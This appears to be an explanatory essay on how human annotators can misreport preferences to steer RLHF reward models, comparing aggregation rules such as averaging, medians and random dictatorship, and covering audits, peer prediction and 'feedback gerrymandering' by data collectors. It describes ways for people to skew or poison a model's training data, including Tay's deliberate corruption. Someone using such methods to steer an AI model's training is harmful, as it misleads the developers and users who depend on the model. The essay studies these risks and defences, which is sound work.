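In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, $k$ annotators judge answers that differ in $d$ numerical features. Annotator $i$'s reward for an answer is the sum of its features, weighted by a private list of weights, $\theta_i$. Annotators only compare pairs of answers, $n$ pairs each, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they choose an answer more often the more its reward exceeds the other's. A strategic annotator can label as if they held any other weights. Welfare is utilitarian, meaning it is the sum of the annotators' true rewards.

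An existing method called Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates each annotator's weights separately and maximises the total reward, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. With plenty of data the allowance disappears and the method simply picks the answer with the highest reported total. Suppose annotator 1 has weights (1, 0) and annotator 2 has weights (0, 1). Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has features (3/4, 0):

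| Answer | True reward for annotator 1 | True reward for annotator 2 | Total, both sincere | Total after the misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If both annotators label sincerely, a wins. Annotator 1 can instead label as if their weights were (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature. This lowers a's reported total to 1/2, so b wins. Annotator 1 gains 1/4 and annotator 2 loses 1/2, so true welfare drops from 1 to 3/4.

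The lie would be hard to spot in the labels, since annotator 1 picks b over a in 56% of comparisons when sincere and 68% when misreporting.

An annotator can benefit from lying here even with only two answers because the method, unlike a majority vote, also counts how strongly each annotator prefers one answer to the other. Annotator 2 can exaggerate in response, and if the weights have no upper limit, whoever claims the stronger preference determines the result.

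Methods that protect the worst-off annotator have the same weakness. MaxMin-RLHF picks the answer whose lowest reward across annotators is highest. If annotator 2's weights are changed to (1/2, 1/2), answer a is worth 1/2 to both annotators, while answer b is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. The method picks answer a if both are sincere, but the same lie makes answer a appear worthless to annotator 1, so the method picks answer b. The worst-off annotator's reward then drops from 1/2 to 3/8, but total reward rises from 1 to 9/8, so the lie improves the outcome by the utilitarian measure.

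Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case for Pessimistic Social Welfare uses a third feature that nobody cares about. Here is a version with 11 annotators, whose weights can have a length of at most 10. Ten of them have weights (1, 0, 0), and annotator 1 has weights (0, 1, 0). Answer a has features of about (0.9999, 0, 0), and b has about (0, 0.01, 0.99995). The true totals across annotators are 9.999 for a and 0.01 for b. If annotator 1 labels as if their weights were (0, 0, 10), b's reported total rises to 9.9995 and b wins. Annotator 1 gains 0.01, while each of the other ten drops from about 0.9999 to 0.

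This construction works only if the honest annotators have weak preferences. Each of the ten uses only a tenth of the permitted strength, so one person reporting at full strength can match all ten combined. If their preferences were also at full strength, a's total would be about 100 and no single report could overturn it.

### The best guarantee a strategyproof method can give

Since both methods invite misreporting, a developer might look for one that never does. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare. The proof turns any such method into a voting rule:

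1. Take an election with $k$ voters and at least four options. Turn each option into an answer with a feature of its own, so that an annotator's weights can express any ranking.
2. Let each annotator value their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0.
3. A strategyproof training method, applied to these annotators, is a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either one annotator is a dictator or at most two options can ever win.
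4. If annotator 1 is a dictator, suppose they rank X first and Y second, while everyone else ranks Y first and X last. The method picks X, for a total of about 1, although Y would give almost $k$.
5. If at most two options can win, suppose everybody ranks both of them below second place. The total is then almost 0.

Randomising doesn't help. Gibbard showed that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite, which they value at 1 and the others value at about 0, but they share a second choice that each values at almost 1. The second choice is worth almost 10 in total, while any dictator's favourite is worth about 1. Rules restricted to two options can't make up the difference, because with many options they will rarely include the shared second choice.

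If no reward is negative, picking one annotator at random and giving them their favourite answer reaches the limit. Each annotator then has a $1/k$ chance of getting their favourite answer, so the expected total reward is at least $1/k$ of the highest possible total.

For 100 annotators, this guarantees only 1% of the best possible welfare. The theorem covers every possible set of preferences, including panels where everyone has a different favourite and the same second choice, so it doesn't predict how much welfare a protected method would lose on a real panel.

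### Taking the median of each weight

A method can avoid the $1/k$ limit if it doesn't have to handle every possible set of preferences and answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose one called Pessimistic Median of MLEs:

1. For each annotator, find the weights that make their own comparisons most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the data can't rule out.
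3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators. Since the individual weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

Medians resist exaggeration. Suppose five annotators give a feature weights of −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4. The mean and the median are both 1. If the last annotator claims a weight of 100, the mean jumps to 20.2 but the median stays at 1. This annotator can move the median only by reporting a weight below 1, which moves it away from the weight they want. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* studies the same problem for single numbers, where each person wants the group's estimate to be as close as possible to their own value. People can manipulate the mean but not the median. For symmetric distributions, though, some other truthful estimators are more accurate than the median.

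With several features, taking medians is no longer enough. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the feature averages a model can achieve form a box, meaning that each can be raised or lowered without affecting the others. The best model then pushes a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. With exact data and an odd number of annotators, the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature.

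The two answers in the first example break this assumption, since switching from a to b raises the first feature and lowers the second. Suppose three annotators have weights (4, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 0). The median weights are (1, 1), so a wins. The first annotator prefers b, by 3 to 2.5, and so reports (4, −1) instead. This lowers the median for the second feature to 0, so b wins and total reward drops from 5 to 4.5. Features of real answers often conflict in this way. For example, a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests more often will usually refuse harmless ones more often too.

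Even if the features do form a box, the method is exactly strategyproof only if it knows the reported weights exactly. Otherwise, leaving out constants and logarithms, the most that annotator $i$ can gain by misreporting is about

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_i$ is larger if the annotator's comparisons cover the range of possible models poorly. Four times as many comparisons per annotator halve this incentive.

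Annotators' main remaining incentive is to exaggerate their preferences without reversing them. If an annotator's weight on a feature is small, a limited set of labels may not show whether it is positive or negative, and a cautious method may then not act on the feature. Overstating the weight makes its sign clear. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this kind of exaggeration doesn't weaken their welfare guarantee.

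With the same omissions, and leaving out coverage as well, the guarantee is that average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The second comes from estimation error, and it shrinks with more comparisons per annotator but grows with the number of annotators. If the number of annotators doubles, each one has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

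Developers rarely collect that much from one person. Community Alignment, a public dataset of preferences over chatbot answers, averages 57 comparisons per annotator across the 2,387 annotators that Wojtowicz and colleagues kept. They described the answers with 15 features. With these numbers, the first term is about 0.08 but the second is over 1,200, so the guarantee is meaningless unless the omitted constants are tiny. The factor $k$ is probably too pessimistic, since the median of a single weight never moves further than the largest individual error.

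The first term has a more basic problem. The lemma behind it requires only that extreme weights are rare, but in a skewed population the median stays different from the mean however many annotators join. In the earlier example, the 80% majority prefers A by 1 point and the minority prefers B by 10. The mean preference favours B by 1.2, and the median preference favours A by 1. The median method therefore picks A regardless of the number of annotators, which gives an average utility of 0.8, when B would give 2.0. More annotators bring the method closer to the best model only if the population's median and mean weights point in the same direction, as they do in a symmetric population.

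### A model that samples like a random annotator

Pessimistic Social Welfare and the median method estimate a separate reward for each annotator, whereas standard RLHF pools the labels regardless of who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this difference changes annotators' incentives.

In their setting, too, everyone values options by a weighted sum of features. The trained model chooses between two options on each question, with the probabilities its reward model predicts. An annotator's welfare is the utility they get from these choices, compared with what they would get if a coin toss decided every question.

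Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a model gives every annotator the same expected welfare as a much simpler procedure, which answers each question by drawing one of the annotators who labelled it and copying their choice. For question $z$, let $q_z$ be its frequency, $\alpha_z$ the difference in features between its two options, and $\mu_z$ the share of labels that favour the first option. As in the proof of the Borda result, the slope of the training loss is zero at its minimum, which here means that

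$$\sum_z q_z\,\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\hat\theta)\,\alpha_z = \sum_z q_z\,\mu_z\,\alpha_z,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the fitted list of weights. Apart from a constant that is the same on both sides, the left side gives the average features of the options that the model chooses. The right side gives the average features of the options that randomly drawn annotators would choose. Every annotator's welfare depends only on these averages, so it is equal in the two cases. The model may still get single questions wrong.

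Now suppose sincere annotators always pick the option they prefer. If ten annotators label every question, each vote has the same effect on welfare as a 10-percentage-point shift in the chance of one option on that question. A false vote shifts the chance towards the option the annotator likes less and brings no benefit elsewhere. Sincere labelling is therefore best whatever the others do, so pooled RLHF is strategyproof.

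This result differs from the burial example, in which an annotator who lied about pairs of answers changed the winner under RLHF's implicit Borda count, because the two cases differ in what happens after the reward model is trained. In the burial example, the highest-scoring of five outputs wins outright, so pushing a rival just below one's favourite changes which output wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model only chooses between two options at a time and samples its choice, so a small change in the labels causes a small change in behaviour. If a developer trains a language model until it nearly always gives the top-scoring answer, the equivalence no longer holds and annotators can again benefit from burial. The equivalence also fails if the questions in training and in use come in different proportions.

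Where the equivalence holds, it limits the harm from malicious annotators as well as strategic ones. Malicious annotators who supply a share $s$ of the labels on every question can at most turn that share of the model's choices from the best possible into the worst possible. This lowers utilitarian welfare by at most $2s$ times the largest achievable gain over coin tosses. An annotator with 1% of the labels can destroy at most 2% of that gain, compared with nearly everything in Kleine Buening and colleagues' example.

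### Overstating noisy preferences

The argument changes if labels are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a sincere annotator who values A one point above B picks A only 73% of the time. Picking A every time pushes the model further towards A. If one of ten annotators does this, A's share of the labels rises by about 2.7 percentage points.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an annotator in this setting always gains by overstating their preference. Doubling any reported strength of preference gives the annotator a better result, so no report is the best one. The closer an annotator comes to always choosing their preferred option, the more they gain.

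An annotator who picks the better answer every time is doing what the instructions ask, and most people wouldn't call that lying. It counts as a misreport only because the model assumes that sincere annotators waver. People do waver somewhat. In the kidney-allocation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, they gave a different answer on 6.9% of repeated comparisons.

Annotators with strong preferences gain little by exaggerating. Someone who values A three points above B already chooses A 95% of the time when sincere, so exaggerating can add only 5 percentage points to A's share of their labels. People with weak preferences have more room to exaggerate, and this can hurt the group. In the example with the 80% majority, the model chooses A about 58% of the time when trained on sincere, noisy labels, and average utility is 1.30. If everyone always picks their favourite, A's share rises to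 80% and average utility drops to 1.04, because the labels no longer show that the majority cares less.

Exaggeration helps when people agree. If everyone values A at 1 and B at 0, the average utility is 0.73 with sincere noisy labels and 1 with exaggerated ones.

### Voting on each question

If annotators always pick the option they prefer and each supplies the same share of the labels on every question, pooled RLHF is equivalent to a random dictatorship, which follows one randomly drawn annotator. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer wouldn't need to train a separate model for each annotator.

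Random dictatorship belongs to a larger family of rules that decide each question by a vote on that question alone. An option that every annotator votes for must win, and an extra vote for an option must never reduce its chance of winning. Every rule in this family is strategyproof, including a plain majority vote on each question. The designer must also fix each annotator's weight before seeing the reports. The first version of the paper by Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) required the designer to announce these weights in advance. The later version drops this requirement because honest reporting is the best strategy under any fixed weights, whether or not the annotators know them.

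In the worst case, random dictatorship can lose all of the achievable welfare. Suppose ten annotators judge answers by how funny and how accurate they are. One gives humour a weight of 9, the other nine give it −1, and all ten give accuracy 0.1. The humour weights cancel, so the best model always chooses the more accurate answer. But each annotator cares more about humour than accuracy, and so decides by humour alone. If the funnier answer is also the more accurate one on half the questions, following any annotator gives the more accurate answer half the time, which is no better for the group than tossing a coin. A majority vote on each question fails in the same way, because votes don't show how much people care.

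This is consistent with the earlier result that a random draw always secures at least $1/k$ of the optimum, because that result holds only when rewards are never negative. Here welfare is the gain over coin tosses, and one annotator's loss can cancel the gains of others.

### The cost on four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues then estimated each person's weights from real choices and calculated how much welfare a random dictatorship would lose. The participants chose between patients waiting for a kidney, between recipients of donated food, between groups of people to save in trolley problems, and between chatbot answers. The loss is a percentage of the best achievable gain over coin tosses. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question:

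| Dataset | Choices about | Features | Welfare loss | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | patients | 5 | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | chatbot answers | 15 | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| 412 Food Rescue | food recipients | 7 | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | trolley problems | 20 | 41.8% | 0.41 |

None of these populations comes close to the worst case. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features are good but differed in how much each one matters. Participants in the other two datasets disagreed more about which features are good.

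A short calculation shows why the loss falls as the margin rises. Suppose everyone cares equally about a question and the majority leads by a margin $M$. The best model always sides with the majority. A randomly drawn annotator does so only part of the time, and the resulting gain over a coin toss is $M$ times the best model's gain. The loss is therefore $1 - M$, which would be 40% if the margin were 0.60 on every question. The measured losses are smaller, partly because margins vary and the questions with large majorities contribute most of the welfare.

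In this simplified case, a majority vote on each question would lose nothing and still be strategyproof. Much of the loss in the table may therefore come from drawing annotators at random rather than from strategyproofness itself. Wojtowicz and colleagues give no figures for majority voting, which would be a useful comparison.

The figures also depend on how well the estimated weights describe people. The weights correctly predicted 88% of held-out choices in the kidney data and 75% in Community Alignment, but only 60% in Moral Machine, where guessing would get 50%. Errors in the weights make people look more divided than they are, so the 41.8% loss is probably too high. The assumption that value is a weighted sum matters less. When a more flexible formula replaced the weighted sum, deploying the original model anyway reduced welfare by between 0.9% and 4.0%.

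How much a developer loses by protecting against misreporting depends on its current method. The table measures losses against a model with access to everyone's true utilities, including how strongly they feel. A developer who pools decisive labels and samples from the result already has something close to a random dictatorship, and would lose almost nothing by adopting one. The losses matter to a developer who estimates individual rewards and averages them, the kind of method a single annotator can exploit.

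Averages can also hide harm to individuals. In Community Alignment, some annotators ended up worse off than under coin tosses, whether the model maximised total welfare, used ordinary RLHF or followed a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to guarantee everyone a minimum, though this lowers average welfare somewhat. Their method gives extra weight to annotators who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so annotators probably have a reason to overstate their losses. The strictest version raises the lowest welfare as far as possible, as MaxMin-RLHF does, and annotator 1 exploited that rule by lying.

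### When protection is worth its cost

A strategyproof rule loses nothing to misreporting, so it beats averaging when misreporting lowers averaging's score by more than the lead averaging has under sincere reports. In the example with two annotators, averaging yields 1 if annotator 1 is sincere and 3/4 if they misreport. Drawing one of the two annotators at random yields 7/8 on average. If annotator 2 is always sincere, the random draw does better than averaging when annotator 1 misreports more than half of the time.

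On larger panels, the limit on how strong a preference annotators can report becomes important. In the example with the 80% majority, suppose nobody can claim that one answer is more than 10 points better than the other, and some members of the majority claim the full 10 for A instead of their true 1. These are the average utilities if annotators otherwise report their exact preferences:

| Rule | Everyone sincere | 20% of all annotators exaggerate |
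|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Random dictatorship | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Averaging is best until just over 13% of all annotators exaggerate, after which random dictatorship is better. The median method is never better than averaging in this example, because it picks A even when everyone is sincere. Without a limit, one annotator in a panel of 100 could switch the result alone by claiming that A is more than 121 points better. A limit of 1 would prevent the majority from exaggerating, but it would also hide the minority's strong preference, so A would still win.

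On the real datasets, misreporting would have to eliminate more than 26% of the achievable gain for Community Alignment, and more than 15.7% for kidney allocation, before a random dictatorship became better than averaging. Neither paper measures how much of the gain misreporting actually eliminates on real annotation data, so it is unknown whether it exceeds these thresholds. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what could happen in the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues use real choices, but they treat the preferences they estimate from those choices as true and never simulate a misreport.

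In the first version, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots but will probably matter more as AI systems make higher-stakes decisions. If they are right, averaging is still the better choice for chatbots when a developer can estimate individual rewards well. The case for protection is stronger in areas like kidney allocation, where people have more reason to misreport and the protected rule lost the least.

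## How annotators differ from voters

The measurements of welfare loss from misreporting come from real or simulated elections in which the voters care who wins. People who label AI outputs have different motives and knowledge and give their answers in different formats, and their employer can check their work in ways that nobody can check a vote. Some of these differences make misreporting less harmful, while others create new reasons to misreport.

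### Motives

A paid annotator usually earns the same whichever answer wins, and may never use the model. If annotators don't care about the outcome, the share of profitable misreports they make, $q$, should be close to zero, and the rule that is best when reports are sincere stays best. This argument doesn't apply to people or firms that do care, such as a regular user, an activist or a firm that wants the model to recommend its products.

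The closest evidence comes from a bargaining game. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 paid online participants respond to proposals for splitting $10. If a participant rejected a proposal, neither side got anything. About half knew that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did, but treated larger offers the same way. In a second experiment, people behaved similarly even when only others would face the AI.

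The same researchers report five such experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The change in behaviour persisted when people played again knowing that their choices no longer trained anything.

Some paid participants will change their answers to influence an AI, even one they will never meet. But doing so cost them very little. In the first experiment, rejecting a $3 offer cost about 0.6 cents on average, because the bonus was 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round out of 24. A webcam picture that reminded people of the training may also have made them feel watched. The participants weren't comparing AI outputs, and an AI that makes fairer offers is probably good for most people who deal with it.

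Treiman and colleagues also mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours because users were deliberately training it to be racist and sexist. Those users were steering the chatbot, but through conversations rather than pooled comparisons.

Paid workers also misreport for money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites findings that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, lie in screening questions to get better-paid work. They may claim a background or a device they don't have. This could distort a dataset meant to balance demographic groups, even if the workers label every item sincerely afterward.

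No one appears to have measured a case of annotators or users misreporting comparisons of their own accord to steer a language model. An and Du list robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem in the field.

### Knowledge of other people's labels

Annotators seldom see each other's labels, and developers disclose little about how they pool them. An annotator who wants to help one answer by ranking its strongest rival insincerely low therefore has to guess which answer that rival is. In Kube and Puppe's laboratory elections, people used far fewer of their chances to manipulate when they couldn't see the other ballots. Lack of information should reduce the loss from manipulation under every rule, which favours whichever rule is best when reports are sincere. Borda probably benefits less than some other rules, since Holliday and colleagues' neural networks could manipulate it with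 very little information.

Exaggerating a noisy preference, which always pays in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, doesn't require this knowledge.

Some raters do have good information. Chatbot Arena publishes its standings, so a firm that wanted to promote its own model would know which rivals to vote against. But the site hides the models' names until the user has voted, so the firm would also have to recognise the models from their answers.

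### Short ballots

Annotators usually compare a few outputs instead of ranking them all, which makes burial harder. In the earlier burial example, one of five raters makes B win by answering that C, D and E are each better than A. Suppose this rater sees only three of the ten possible pairs, drawn at random, while the others answer all ten and the developer gives each pair equal weight. The rater can then make B win in only 4 of the 120 possible draws, so the lie's chance of success falls from 100% to about 3%. One of those draws contains A's comparisons with C, D and E, and the other three contain two of those comparisons plus A against B.

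If everyone answers only three pairs, each label has more influence on the result, and some of this protection disappears. Short ballots also limit how a developer can reduce any remaining loss, because pairs don't provide enough information for rules such as (m/2)-approval.

Numerical ratings are easier to exploit. If three annotators score an answer from 0 to 100 and the developer averages their scores, one who reports 100 instead of 60 raises the average by 13 points.

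### Effects on unseen outputs

Unlike a vote, which counts in one election, a label also affects outputs the annotator never saw. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who weren't among the annotators. An annotator may therefore have a reason to lie about which of two responses they prefer, because the label will affect other outputs.

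Suppose 90% of users' questions are medical and the rest are casual chat. Annotators want long answers to medical questions and short ones in chat, but the reward model can detect only length. Sincere labels favour the long answer 90% of the time. A model that samples long answers at that rate gives the length people want 82% of the time. If the annotators claim to prefer long answers in chat too, the model always gives long answers, which is the length people want 90% of the time.

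Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof that pooled RLHF can be strategyproof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the model's features capture everything annotators care about. They acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate when features are missing. Real reward models detect far more than length, so the incentive to lie is probably weaker in practice. The lie in this example helps everyone, but annotators who disagree could use the same method against each other.

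This increases the possible loss under any rule used to train a single model, and gives no clear reason to prefer one rule over another. Even a separate vote on each question doesn't remove the incentive if the trained model can't match the result of every vote.

### Few labels per prompt, many per dataset

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 team kept three labels per item. With so few, one false label often decides the majority. The table shows how often the other labels split evenly, if annotators label independently:

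| Honest annotators who prefer the leading answer | One label decides, out of three | One label decides, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 35% |
| 90% | 18% | 5% |

If the developer records the split instead of the majority verdict, one false label always shifts the result, but only by a third with three labels or a fifth with five. With three labels, recording the majority gives a false label more influence on average than recording the split if fewer than about 79% of honest annotators agree, and less if more do. Misreporting is therefore a reason to record the split on contested prompts, which leads towards Borda, and the majority verdict where people mostly agree.

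A single annotator has very little influence over a whole dataset. In the Community Alignment data, a typical annotator contributed about 0.04% of the labels. If those labels were spread evenly over the questions, the earlier limit for pooled RLHF with decisive labels implies that one malicious annotator could destroy less than 0.1% of the achievable welfare gain. A group that supplied 10% of the labels could destroy up to 20%. Collecting labels from more annotators reduces each individual's influence, but it doesn't protect against an organised group that grows with the dataset.

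### Inconsistent annotators

Voting studies assume that every voter has a true ranking. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether annotators' answers are stable enough for this assumption to make sense. They used two public datasets: PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which they rate how harmful prompts are. They compared pairs of very similar items scored by the same person and counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

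In 44 of the PRISM cases, the annotator had scored the same exchange differently. The researchers judged that 25 of these people had no real preference. One of them scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In another 14 cases, people seemed to have made up a preference on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer on a controversial celebrity was balanced or evasive. Most of the rest looked like mistakes in doing the task.

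Wording also affected the ratings. When two PluriHarms prompts meant the same thing, an annotator's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another.

This inconsistency doesn't cancel out when ratings are averaged. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. Because of this gap, filtering out inconsistent annotators could flip the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The reported 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves, although the paper's summary describes it as the shift caused by filtering. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

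Even that is far more than one strategic annotator could achieve, since one person on a panel of 100 can move an average rating by at most one point. Part of the gap between the halves may come from the scale, though, because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't easily screen for inconsistent annotators in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

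A consistency filter would not stop strategic annotators either. Someone who has decided to call every prompt on a topic harmless is perfectly consistent and passes the filter, while an honest annotator who hesitates may fail it. Removing annotators also gives more weight to those who remain, so if half the panel is removed, a strategic annotator who stays has twice the influence.

### Audits, payments and weights

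Employers deal with the same annotators repeatedly, so they can reward good work and drop people who do badly. They can check the work by mixing in questions with known answers. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) combines bonuses with audits so that annotators who are shown an AI's answer still have a reason to check it. In a test on data about approval of Joe Biden, the method kept annotators' effort above zero and gave more precise estimates than methods that ignored their incentives, even when the employer had misjudged how burdensome annotators found the work. The method addresses laziness more than steering, but audits would also make it risky to give false answers to checkable questions.

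Many questions about helpfulness or tone have no correct answer to check. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays annotators for how well their reports predict a colleague's report. Suppose people who find an answer harmful expect 70% of colleagues to agree, while people who find it harmless expect 40% of colleagues to call it harmful. The employer treats the report "harmful" as a 70% forecast and "harmless" as a 40% forecast, and pays one dollar minus the squared error:

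| The annotator's true view | Expected pay for the truth | Expected pay for a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 79 cents | 70 cents |
| Harmless | 76 cents | 67 cents |

Honesty pays better as long as colleagues are honest. But if everybody reports "harmful" regardless of their view, each earns 91 cents, more than they would by being honest. The employer also has to know the 70% and 40% figures. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" from 2004 avoids the need for these figures by also asking people to predict others' answers and rewarding answers that are more common than predicted.

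Payments work best on annotators who have the least reason to steer the model. In this example, lying costs the annotator 9 cents, which is enough to discourage someone with no stake in the model, but not an activist who values changing it at more than 9 cents.

Developers can also give reliable annotators more weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each comparison has a hidden true answer. Its method estimates that answer from the labels, scores annotators by how well they match it, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It also gives contested comparisons less weight in training, down to half the maximum when reliable annotators split evenly.

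Weighting annotators by their agreement with an estimated answer gives those who want more weight a reason to misreport. Hao and Duan prove that this method isn't truthful, because a worker can look more reliable by copying the majority. Copying makes the majority look larger than it is and hides minority views, even though the worker isn't trying to steer the model. An employer who adopts such weights may therefore create strategic behaviour among people who had no stake before.

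Hao and Duan propose a different way to adjust weights, for tasks where the correct answer becomes known later. Their examples are whether a road is congested and whether a radio channel is free. Each round has three steps:

1. Every worker reports a probability that the first of two answers is right.
2. The platform averages these reports, using the workers' current weights, and fine-tunes the model on the result.
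3. Once the truth is known, the platform multiplies each worker's weight by $1 - \alpha e$, where $e$ is the worker's average squared error in that round and $\alpha$ is a small constant.

A worker who is 60% sure expects a squared error of 0.24 after reporting 60%, and 0.40 after claiming certainty, so honest reports keep the most weight. This depends on the exact formula for updating weights. The standard method Hedge, for example, shrinks weights exponentially as errors grow, which slightly rewards gambling, so workers gain by exaggerating.

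The platform's total error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most $3\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$ over $T$ rounds with $N$ workers. With five workers, the average excess per round is at most 0.12 after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000. The median report is less accurate because it never gives the best worker more weight. If the later check is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, a worker's best report differs from their true belief by at most $\varepsilon$.

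In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one held over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. When the platform could ask only one worker per round, that worker's share reached nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to detect whether radio channels were busy. Their method beat all the alternatives they tried, while Hedge and agreement-based weighting made the model worse. This test used reports based on radio measurements, so it doesn't show how human annotators would respond.

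The guarantee has two limits that matter for chatbots. It applies only to questions with a correct answer, which questions of taste don't have. It also assumes that workers want weight for its own sake, but a worker who wants a particular result could build up weight through honest reports and then use it on one important lie. Separately, the method concentrates influence in the most accurate person, which makes sense for traffic but not when people legitimately want different things.

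Employers have the least control over the raters who have the most at stake. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are infeasible when feedback comes from anonymous users. For paid staff, checks probably reduce the loss from strategic reports enough to justify keeping the rule that works best when reports are sincere, as long as the checks don't reward conformity. The case for a rule that limits the influence of any one report is stronger for open feedback from users.

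### Honest feedback from selected people

An employer can also steer the result without any false reports, by choosing who judges which items. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) study this in *Feedback Gerrymandering*. Suppose Alice tends to call health answers unsafe and political answers safe, Bob does the opposite, and each judges one answer truthfully. If Alice judges the political answer and Bob the health answer, both answers will probably get the label "safe". If they swap, both will probably get "unsafe".

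In tests on existing ratings of chatbot safety and of hazards in road videos, the collector used people's past judgments to predict how they would rate new items, then assigned people to items so as to push scores up or down. Each person's workload and the number of judges per item stayed fixed, so the collector gained nothing from people who are equally harsh about everything. The method relies on people who are harsh about some topics and lenient about others.

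Models trained on these honest ratings shifted in the intended direction on items that nobody had judged for training. In the main test on road videos, average hazard scores rose by 3.6 points out of 100 when the aim was to raise them and fell by 3.5 when the aim was to lower them, compared with assignments that ignored past judgments. The effect persisted with panels of six instead of three. In the chatbot data, the share of responses that the model flagged as unsafe rose by 5 to 63 percentage points across four set-ups, though one increase was compatible with no change. Liu and colleagues measured scores and accuracy rather than welfare, so the harm to the group is unknown.

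When a collector steers results by choosing who judges what, nobody misreports, so a test for lying would not detect it and a strategyproof rule would not prevent it. The collector can predict annotators' judgments from the same history an employer uses to check their work. In one set-up, 10,400 past judgments guided the choice of 312 new ones. In the road videos, making some assignments by a rule that ignored people's judgments narrowed the gap between the models steered up and those steered down, without reducing anyone's participation.
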